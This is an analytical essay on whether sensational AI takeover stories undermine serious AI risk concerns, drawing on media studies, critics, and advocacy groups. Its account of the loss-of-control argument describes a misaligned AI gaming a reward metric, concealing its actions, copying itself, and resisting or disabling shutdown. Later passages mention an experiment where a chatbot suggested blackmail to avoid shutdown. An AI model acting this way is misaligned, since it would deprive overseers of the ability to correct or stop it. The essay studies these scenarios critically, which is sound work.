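# Do Sensational AI Takeover Stories Damage the Credibility of Real AI Risk Concerns?

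## What counts as a sensational takeover story, and what credibility means

An AI takeover story describes artificial intelligence escaping human control, usually with disastrous results. The idea is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people destroy their machines because they fear the machines will supplant them. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing cited the novel in the one piece where he raised the prospect himself.

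The theme reached politics in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated that warning to the European Parliament in September, according to the critical account in *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In 2025, the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, revived the alarm by presenting superintelligence as an imminent threat to civilisation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects to that presentation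 and treats the danger as speculative.

People who are seriously concerned about an AI takeover disagree about whether sensational stories about it help or hurt their case.

### The argument behind the stories

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

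Suppose developers build a system that can make long plans and carry them out. They train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right rather than writing its goal into it line by line, so the goal it ends up with can differ from the one they intended. Researchers call this misalignment. For example, if the developers reward the system for a factory's output as shown on a dashboard, it might learn to raise the dashboard figure instead of the output. Correcting the system would lower that figure, so if it plans well enough to foresee this, it has a reason to prevent the correction. It could hide what it does, copy itself elsewhere or disable the off switch. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal, since a system achieves nothing once it is off. If the system is also better at resisting correction than the developers are at imposing it, they lose control of it.

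Nothing in this argument requires malice or consciousness, just as a chess program can trap a queen without having feelings about it. Sceptics can still doubt that training produces goals stable enough to defend, or that a system could hide its plans from the people testing it. The academic literature has not always left consciousness out of the argument either. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar. One author described AI developing motives as it became aware of its "own mortality".

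The evidence so far covers only parts of the argument for takeover risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, cites experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component abilities, but says current systems still fall short of what a full loss of control would require. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the plausibility of such scenarios as weak. It attributed this to immature testing and added that the rating was "not a determination that loss-of-control risk is low". Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

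Retellings tend to leave out some of the ways people could lose control of AI. People could survive but no longer matter much. They could also lose control without a revolt, by handing it over gradually or by releasing a highly independent system on purpose. The term "loss of control" is also vague enough for headline writers to apply it to very different events. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that it covers a "very wide spectrum". Read literally, it includes a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails.

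### One warning told four ways

Take a single warning, that a future AI system might evade shutdown and leave people unable to regain control. The four versions below are invented. The first is an argued claim:

> Companies train AI systems by rewarding results, and a system can learn to earn the reward without serving the purpose behind it. A system that plans well enough has a reason to avoid being shut down. Experiments have shown parts of this behaviour, but not yet a system that can carry it through. Before releasing a system, developers should have to prove that they can stop it.

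A reader can dispute each sentence of this passage separately. It includes a mechanism, an acknowledged limit and a proposed remedy. It is also longer than most people will read and contains nothing they can picture.

The same warning as a bare probability:

> There is a one in ten chance that AI will end human civilisation.

A probability given without its reasoning conveys the stakes quickly, but listeners can't check it and can only judge the person speaking. Researchers often use such numbers too. Human-IST (2026), summarising the review by Bareis and colleagues, describes calculations of probability as very widespread in the field and objects to the suggestion that one can "calculate" the future. That objection is fair when a number is offered alone, but a number given with its reasoning lets the listener see how strongly the speaker holds the conclusion.

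As a dramatised scenario:

> At 3:07 on a Tuesday morning in 2031, the system copies itself to servers in four countries. Engineers shut down the original machine an hour later, but it is already empty, and by Friday the ports have closed.

The mechanism is now easier to imagine than it was in the argued version. But the date and the four countries imply knowledge that nobody has, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The low probability of one plot is much weaker evidence against the danger in general, because many other plots could lead to the same outcome.

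And as a conspiratorial story:

> It has already got out. The companies know, and so do the governments, which is why you will never see the logs.

The conspiratorial version of the story adds a culprit and a secret, and it can't be disproved because the missing logs now count as proof. It also changes the remedy from better controls, which would address a technical failure, to exposing the plotters. Companies do sometimes withhold information, and a journalist can check an allegation that a named firm hid a specific test result, but the conspiratorial version makes no claim that definite.

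### When a warning is sensational

These versions differ in whether the story's certainty, detail or imagery goes beyond the evidence offered for it. The size of the claim doesn't matter. If an astronomer announced, with orbital data, that an asteroid would strike the Earth in March, the claim would be about as extreme as possible but not sensational. Even a modest claim can be presented sensationally. A 2023 *Daily Mail* headline, "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", used the image of a robot uprising for a story about employment.

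A story's format does not determine whether it is sensational either. A scenario can pass the test if its writers label it as one possibility and give their reasons. A film contains no claim about evidence, so the test applies to anyone who presents the film as a forecast. Whether comparisons with *The Terminator* do damage is a separate dispute.

People can apply this test and still disagree about particular warnings, because they disagree about the evidence. Bareis and colleagues hold that futures of this kind can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible, and they find most of the literature bold and poorly supported. Someone who shares that view will class almost any confident warning as sensational, while someone persuaded by the steps above and by the shutdown experiments will class the same warning as blunt. The critics' review was based on a September 2024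 search of two journal databases, so it missed the later experiments and left out the blogs, books and unreviewed papers where much of the debate takes place. Its criticism is therefore fair as applied to a body of journal articles, but weaker against the best version of the argument.

### How much of the news is alarmist

Sensational stories about AI takeover were prominent in the news in 2023. *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover that June, and another outlet warned of evil superhuman robots rising up "like the Terminator". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece critical of such coverage, cites both examples.

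Critics most readily cite a British study, *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, in which Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 UK newspaper headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. "Impending Danger" was the largest category, with 248 headlines (37 per cent), followed by plain explanation at 26 per cent; headlines about useful or beneficial AI made up 13 per cent. The share of danger headlines ranged from 29 per cent at the *Daily Mail* to 50 per cent at the *Daily Star*, with *The Times*, perhaps surprisingly, at 47. But the danger category included any severe disruption, and the *Mail*'s headline about jobs is one of the paper's examples. The 37 per cent therefore covers alarm of every kind, in headlines alone, during five months of unusual excitement. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared whole articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch and found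 that the news came to associate AI more closely with danger, while attention to the subject rose tenfold.

Takeover itself is much rarer. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 that reported some harm or risk, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, while 7.24 per cent covered existential risk, a category that included extinction, loss of control and misalignment. That is under 3 per cent of all the articles. The figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the articles and put about 15 per cent of a checked sample into a plainly wrong category, and paywalls kept many articles out. Even with a large error, existential risk would still appear far less often than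 societal risks.

Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 per cent of their harm stories against 6.8 per cent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second paper by the same team, found that when outlets in the United States covered AI safety, right-leaning ones wrote about mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick.

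Most of the remaining coverage is business news, and much of it is favourable. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites a 2018 study in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which found that nearly 60 per cent of UK articles on AI followed from an industry product, initiative or announcement. Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 studies in *The coverage of AI in the news media* and found that coverage was mainly positive and speculative but became more alarmist after ChatGPT. The newest studies describe milder coverage still. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a cautious tone in three leading US dailies, with more on everyday uses than on speculative futures. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 per cent of 498 articles as positive, though articles about AI in companies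 were unlikely to focus on catastrophe. Images of AI are also less sensational than their reputation suggests. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from the German press in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* and found more people than robots.

Doom may seem to be everywhere partly because frightening stories get noticed more. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked 25 scholars in 2020 which stories about AI dominated, and the answers included "existentially spectacular" tales of superintelligence. The three acknowledge that this is evidence about what scholars notice. A *Guardian* writer reported in 2023 that the newspaper's piece on worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its piece on best cases. People also learn about AI outside newspapers. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang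 and colleagues, 2021) cites a US survey in which 58 per cent of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, none of which these newspaper counts cover.

The counts also record alarm without comparing each alarming claim with its evidence, so none of them measures sensationalism in the sense used here. All the articles they cover predate the warnings of September 2026.

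### Credibility, and how researchers measure it

Counting stories does not show how they affect readers, and Sanguinetti found hardly any studies that connect coverage of AI with public perception of it. Part of the difficulty is that people shift between three meanings of "credibility". The first is trust in a speaker, or how expert and honest the audience thinks that person is. The second is belief in a particular message. The third is the standing of the issue, or whether people regard AI risk as something that serious adults discuss.

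The credibility of a speaker, a claim and an issue can change separately. An audience may still respect a scientist after rejecting her forecast of extinction, and a viewer may disbelieve every scene of a film but come away thinking that governments should look into AI. Critics of lurid stories most fear damage that spreads from one kind of credibility to another. In their view, one campaigner's wild claim makes people take the issue less seriously, and they are then less receptive to the next speaker, even if that speaker has exaggerated nothing.

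Studies of warnings usually measure some of the following outcomes rather than "credibility" as a whole. The outcomes are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to produce.

| Outcome | What researchers typically record |
|---|---|
| Attention | Whether people click, watch or remember |
| Belief | Whether they think the claim is true, or how likely they think it is |
| Concern | How worried they say they are |
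| Understanding | Whether they can explain the danger correctly |
| Policy support | Whether they favour a rule, a pause or a ban |
| Action | Whether they donate, write to a representative or change their vote |

A message can raise one of these and lower another. The *Guardian*'s readership figures measure attention, not how many readers believed the piece. A story in which machines become conscious and turn on their makers might well increase concern but reduce understanding, by leaving people convinced that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious.

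Researchers mainly use survey experiments to separate these effects. They randomly assign people to read different texts, or an unrelated one, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce is due to the text.

To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers use the standardised effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If readers of a warning average 4.6 on a seven-point scale of concern, the comparison group averages 4.3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2, which is small by convention. The average reader of the warning would be more concerned than about 58 per cent of the comparison group.

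## The view that lurid stories discredit a real danger

Some of the sharpest critics of takeover stories are worried about AI themselves. They think companies may build systems that nobody can control, and they want governments to act. They complain that lurid versions of the danger are easy to laugh off, which makes it harder for people who describe the danger carefully to be taken seriously.

### Gary Marcus's objection

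Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who founded a machine-learning company, has criticised both AI firms and AI doomsayers. In a CGTN interview, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he said he was not very concerned about extinction because the scenarios were "not that concrete", but he worried that people were building AI systems they could not control well. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and thinks companies' self-regulation is not enough.

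In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He valued Coxon's testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, since Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies. But he doubted that people who know how to build AI also know how wars work, or how the world would respond to an attack. Marcus wrote that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a machine would kill every human being, even if it wanted to take over, was superintelligent and could not be unplugged. The best attempt he knew of was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he credited as a call to take AI risk seriously, though he found its account of the extinction itself weak.

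That gap is in the argument for extinction, not the argument for loss of control, since a system could leave most people alive and still be impossible to correct. Marcus's objection therefore does not apply to the danger he himself described in 2023.

Six days later, Marcus made a related complaint about Senator Bernie Sanders, who had judged AI probably more dangerous than nuclear war. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), he wrote that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war draw on Hiroshima, Nagasaki, weapons tests and known numbers of warheads, and that nothing comparable supports the figure for AI.

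Marcus says that "end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse, but the harm he describes is mainly financial. He says a decade of extinction talk has drawn investors to the leading AI companies and made those companies more powerful. He does not say that the public has stopped trusting people who warn about AI.

### What scholars said about the dominant stories

Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. The scholars disliked the most common stories about AI, which they thought presented it as either a miracle cure or a menace. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies, all of which profit from attention. *The Terminator* was the film they mentioned most. One said that vivid thought experiments in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two well-known writers on superintelligence, make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't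 mean it is the greatest risk.

These scholars offer limited support for the view, however, because most of them did not believe in the danger. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. One, judging the AI of 2020, dismissed both the threat to jobs and the "Humans are doomed!" story as "absolute nonsense", arguing that no system could do anything like what most humans can. Chubb and colleagues show that scholars thought the stories misled people about AI, but not that the stories had discredited a danger the scholars believed in.

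### Four ways a story could do damage

People who say that lurid stories "discredit" AI risk usually have one or more of four different things in mind.

A warning about AI may sound so much like a film that listeners take it for fiction. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that "all this crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on the problem, because people who pictured robots with guns would find the concern ridiculous. Such dismissals are easy to find. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) described Yudkowsky and Soares's book as partly "third-rate sci-fi". Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes a US congressman who argued for light regulation by saying that AI's harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". But the reason someone gives for dismissing a warning may not be their real reason. The congressman, for example,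 might have opposed regulation anyway and mentioned robots because it helped his argument.

The little testing that exists gives this claim weak support. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects. Asked to imagine a bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*. The students did not usually take the films as forecasts, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested a label instead of a film, and found that public support for a campaign against autonomous weapons was the same whether the survey called them "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons", although the scarier name did affect media coverage. A name is a much weaker stimulus than a two-hour film, and autonomous weapons are a different danger from an AI takeover, but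 the result is some evidence that silly-sounding words alone do not discredit a serious cause.

Listeners may also judge the whole case by its weakest advocates. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics attacked film plots instead of the arguments, and sometimes attributed those plots to writers who had taken pains to reject them. Listeners may also judge the case by an advocate's associates. The Spectator's review *The end is nigh* mentions that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the centre of a cryptocurrency collapse. This connection has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, and the review still says that Yudkowsky, unlike most people who shout that the sky is falling, should not be ignored.

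Clara Collier, who says she seriously worries about superintelligent AI, makes a better case for this concern. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the same book, she objects to praising a weak argument for drawing attention to the subject. She thinks the book's conclusion depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, an idea the book covers in only two sentences. (Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not need such a leap.) The book's proposal to forbid anyone from owning more than eight top-end AI chips without international monitoring begins to make sense if one system will leap ahead of everyone. If several systems improve over years, people will have chances to catch them misbehaving, and studying today's models is worthwhile. A reader who notices the gap in the argument may reject both the sudden and the gradual versions of the danger.

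Predictions that give a date can fail publicly. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) reminded *Guardian* readers that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the AI industry's poor record of prediction as a reason to discount current warnings from people in the industry. Forlini (2026) put a new date in a headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

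How much a missed date should reduce trust in a speaker depends on what the speaker said. Yudkowsky's 2010 date was unhedged, and its failure should count heavily against the method that produced it. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If humanity is still here in ten years, a listener who had thought the chance equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero should lower their confidence in the 10 per cent figure only from 50 per cent to about 47 (0.45 divided by 0.95), because survival was the likely outcome either way. The fear is that real audiences will be much harsher and will hold a missed date against people who never named one,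 even though, as Shariatmadari points out, a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

Finally, the stories may teach people who believe them to look for the wrong danger. Someone who concludes from films that AI attacks because it hates people, becomes conscious or gets a robot body will watch for anger, consciousness and robots. They may feel safe with a polite chatbot and see nothing alarming in a report that a system hid what it was doing during a test.

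A single story could do some of this damage and not the rest, and each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | What researchers should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners treat the warning as fiction | An argued warning seems less plausible to people who read it with a film reference than to people who read it without one | The reference makes no difference, or makes the warning more plausible |
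| Listeners judge the case by its weakest advocates | People who first meet a bad argument for AI risk give a separate, sound one a lower rating | The sound argument does equally well, or gains by contrast |
| Missed dates cost trust | After the date passes, trust falls in the speaker and also in others who gave no date | Trust falls only in the speaker, or not at all |
| Audiences learn the wrong danger | People who see the dramatic version more often give hatred, consciousness or robots as the cause, and overlook signs such as concealment | They explain the danger as accurately as anyone else |

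### The dispute over *The Terminator*

In *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity and sends killer androids back in time. Advocates of work on AI risk have spent years telling people that this is not what they mean. In a 2018 podcast with Yudkowsky, Sam Harris called the idea of AI turning "spontaneously malicious" a cartoon, and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who illustrate every article with a Terminator. Eden likewise contrasts the film's malevolent machine with the real concern, a system that is indifferent to people and harms them because they are in its way.

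In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the blogger skluug (2022) points out that Skynet isn't malevolent in that sense. A character in the first film explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", and Skynet fights back. In the loss-of-control argument, a system would resist shutdown for the same reason.

The Terminator films also get other things right. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in *The case for Terminator analogies* (Slow Boring, 2022), quotes a speech from the second film in which Skynet takes over strategic defence only after its maker's computers have flown bombers with a "perfect operational record". People could plausibly lose control this way, handing it over because the technology has worked so far. In the third film, the heroes learn that destroying one company's research only delayed Skynet.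 Yglesias reads this as a fair picture of military competition, in which no state wants to stop first.

The time travel is nonsense, but nobody mistakes it for a forecast. The more misleading errors are these:

- The films give most of their screen time to androids, so the danger seems to come from bodies. The loss-of-control argument needs only software. A BBC article that Yglesias criticises made this very mistake when it reassured readers that AI was a long way from controlling a body.
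- People win fights against the machines. A system much more capable than its makers would have no reason to offer them a fair fight.
- Skynet becomes "self-aware" just before the attack, which suggests that consciousness is the trigger. Yglesias himself treats self-awareness as part of what would have to be plausible, though the argument does not require it.
- Nothing in the speeches explains how training could give a system a goal that its makers did not intend, and the disaster happens in one night. Slow loss of control, through people handing over more and more decisions, has no place in the plot.

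Films can avoid these mistakes. One scholar in the interviews said that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, put the mission above the lives of the crew, and called that "an error of specification", which is a fair short description of misalignment.

Although *The Terminator* gets things wrong, skluug argues that denying its resemblance to AI risk confuses people. An advocate says that AI risk is nothing like the film, then describes machines that become more powerful than people, do not share their goals and wipe them out. The listener wonders whether they have misunderstood or the advocate is hiding something. Denial doesn't remove the embarrassment either, because people find the film silly largely for the idea of an AI exterminating humanity, which the advocate believes.

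After readers objected, the same blogger partly conceded the point in *followup on terminator*, saying that "Yes, like Terminator" probably leaves people picturing a humanoid robot on a heap of skulls when they should picture researchers working on a technical problem. One commenter added that engineers and policy staff decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time, and may dismiss one that looks silly. But another, Aryeh Englander, said that when he explained AI risk to people, the comparison rarely made it seem less plausible and often made it feel more real, especially if he pointed out the differences at once. This is one person's impression, but it at least comes from real conversations.

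The script contradicts the charge that Skynet acts out of hatred, so it is also wrong to say flatly that "it's nothing like *The Terminator*". The objections about robots and self-awareness are still valid, since the film shows both, and one of the students in Budapest imagined "a kind of serious civil war, humans against robots". The most accurate short answer is that Skynet's reason for fighting back is a real concern, but its robots and its awakening are not. Neither side of the dispute has measured whether viewers carry the film's errors over into their judgement of real systems.

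### Where the view is weakest

People who hold this view report reactions they have met or expect to meet, but rarely show that anyone has lost trust. The mathematician Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that discussion of the subject runs into questions such as "haven't we heard this before?" and suspicions of company hype. But he was announcing a public warning signed by 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society, who had seen AI's progress in their own field and were not put off by other people's exaggerations. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writes that repeated alarms are making the public suspicious, but cites no measurement of this.

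Evidence against the view comes from Marcus, who concedes in the post about Sanders that "the doomer narrative is winning" and cites a new poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Coxon's interview did not make the danger look ridiculous, at least in the first week. Experiments on fiction don't support the view either. *It's the End of the World and They Know It (2018)* reports three in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, even violence, but did not lower their political trust. This evidence is only indirect, because the experiments measured trust in politics rather than trust in people who warn about AI. But it does suggest that researchers who look only for disbelief could miss a worse effect.

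The critics also disagree about which warnings are lurid. Piper objects to the robots, Collier to skipped steps in an argument, and Marcus to the missing account of how everyone dies. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, objects to putting odds on extinction at all, which he compares to late-night talk in a student dormitory. Many people treated Hubinger's estimate as a gaffe or as fear marketing, although Axios notes that some of the most influential people in AI had been saying similar things for years. Marcus also gave mixed judgments of a single warning. In *Two dire warnings* (2026), he thought Coxon exaggerated the timing but found his account of thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)"; a week later he wrote of Coxon's "tall tales". He may have had different parts of the story in mind, but his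 comments leave it unclear whether Coxon's warning was the damaging kind.

The view is too easy to defend if critics can decide afterwards which warnings were lurid, because they can then blame any loss of trust on the lurid ones and credit any gain to the sober ones. To test the view fairly, researchers have to classify warnings as lurid or sober before measuring their effects, and they have to sample more than the general public. The commenter who worried about busy engineers and policy staff may have been right about them even if most voters are becoming more alarmed, and a poll of the general public would not show it.

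## The view that stark warnings help

"Will some people be turned off? Maybe," Yudkowsky said of the book he wrote with Soares, in an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025). He thought somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded. A *New York Times* reviewer compared the book to spending time with "the most annoying students you met in college" while they were on mushrooms.

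People who defend stark warnings believe that stating the danger plainly is both honest and effective, though a warning could be honest without being effective.

### Why the 2025 book is so blunt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, chose its tone before the book came out. MIRI (2024) announced in a communications strategy that it wanted the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Well-wishers had advised its staff to conserve their credibility and stay inside the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered respectable in politics. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations already took the diplomatic approach, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, so hardly anyone was speaking candidly. Second, audiences notice political manoeuvring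 and have grown numb to it. Most importantly, MIRI thought only the full message could motivate a step as drastic as a worldwide shutdown.

That last reason depends on how much good smaller measures would do. The blog post *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the choice "a math problem". In an invented example, a modest law has a 50% chance of passing and would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, while a worldwide halt has a 5% chance and would cut it by 50 points. On average, the halt would cut the risk by 2.5 points and the law by 0.5, so the halt is the better bet. But if the law would cut the risk by ten points, its average rises to 5 points and it becomes the better bet. Someone who thinks the danger is grave can therefore still have a good reason to ask for less than a halt.

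MIRI accepted that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it "in the short term", but expected to keep its reputation for straight talk. In effect, MIRI conceded part of the critics' case, since being discounted is a loss of credibility. It offered no evidence that the loss would be temporary.

The book is blunt, in line with the strategy. It says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and "We are not exaggerating for effect." *Book review*, a post on the technical-writing blog I'd Rather Be Writing, quotes the passage. The reviewer enjoyed the book but found such absolute statements a little off-putting.

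### The argument from candour

Some people who fear extinction from AI talk in public about milder risks. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Any guests who privately agreed had given the official a false impression of their views.

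Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two campaigners against the race to build superhuman AI, made the harshest version of this argument in 2023. They wrote that people who hide their beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others are lying, whatever their intentions. They were attacking people who privately thought AI development should stop but publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building as long as they meet certain safety conditions. One reader objected that this stretches the word "lie", and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, as long as they don't hide their real preference.

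The reader is right about second-best policies, but the main argument still holds. If an expert who thinks there is a one in ten chance of extinction tells a minister only about biased hiring software, the minister will be misinformed even if everything the expert said was true.

Candour, however, requires people with different estimates of the risk to say different things. Albergotti cites a survey from late 2023 in which nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a median chance of extinction of 5 per cent. An expert who agrees with that figure is candid if she says "about one in twenty", but would mislead people if she repeated the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument for candour therefore supports everyone stating their own estimate rather than adopting a more frightening one.

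Soares also thinks that softened warnings fail as a tactic, because listeners sense that something is "fishy". His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussed AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, and concluded that the message about extinction had not reached them. He reasoned that people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed, and Soares admits that the episode fits both theories.

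He finds better evidence in early reactions to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. These reactions come from a few well-connected readers, so they are weak evidence of how millions of people respond to a headline.

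### Taking the warning to the public

Advocates also say they spent years talking to too few people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. That money helped put people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI, behind jobs and human relationships.

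A low ranking doesn't prove that people are unaware, since someone can know about a danger and still worry more about their job. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, has more direct evidence about politicians. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026), write that in most of ControlAI's 300-odd meetings with lawmakers, the lawmaker had never had extinction risk explained to them. They were appealing for funds, so they had an interest in finding lawmakers uninformed. Still, lawmakers should have been among the first people reached by a decade of elite advocacy.

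Miotti and colleagues blame experts who are not straightforward. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. When a US senator asked whether he had jobs in mind, Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment.

ControlAI's strategy, as Alfour describes it in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), is to get people's attention, inform them, persuade them, and then ask them to act. Attention comes first because even an excellent explanation is useless to someone who never sees it. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to the Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science channel run by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. By January 2026 the organisation had made 14 such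 videos with creators who had over 20 million subscribers between them, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*.

Others have taken the same approach. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators, including one who had made videos about novels. The fellowship required 60 per cent of their output during that time to deal with AI's effects on society. Not all of their videos predict doom, and one fellow mostly discusses AI and work.

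These figures are good evidence that creators can win attention, but weak evidence of the effects that should follow. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told fellow creators about a video that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he found deep in the research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. Even the makers of such videos may not be convinced. After his paid episode, Green said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

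ControlAI does measure action, which few campaigns do. When it asks its 180,000 email subscribers to contact a lawmaker, about 2 per cent, or some 3,600, respond. Its advertising plans also show that getting people's attention is far from getting them to understand. On cautious assumptions, $16 million a year would show its adverts to every American adult about three times. But Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so they would do better to show it to a tenth of adults about 30 times each.

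Alarming people without giving them a way to act has its own dangers. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such violence may have been foreseeable, because the movement had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear into political action. ControlAI partly addresses this by asking viewers to write to their representatives.

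### Making it easier for others to speak

In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), Soares says that many people who fear AI also fear seeming alarmist. He hoped the book would "break that logjam". If everyone who is worried keeps quiet, each will think the worry is eccentric. Once a few people speak, the rest risk less by joining them.

ControlAI tries to start this process among politicians by asking them to sign a public statement. More than 110 British lawmakers have signed, about half of those it briefed, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares that record favourably with other British campaigns. But the statement is much milder than the briefings. It notes that leading scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, says that superintelligence would compromise security, and asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A lawmaker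 could sign it without believing that extinction is likely or wanting a ban. The signatures are decent evidence that frank talk doesn't scare lawmakers away, at least those willing to take the meeting, but poor evidence that it changes their minds.

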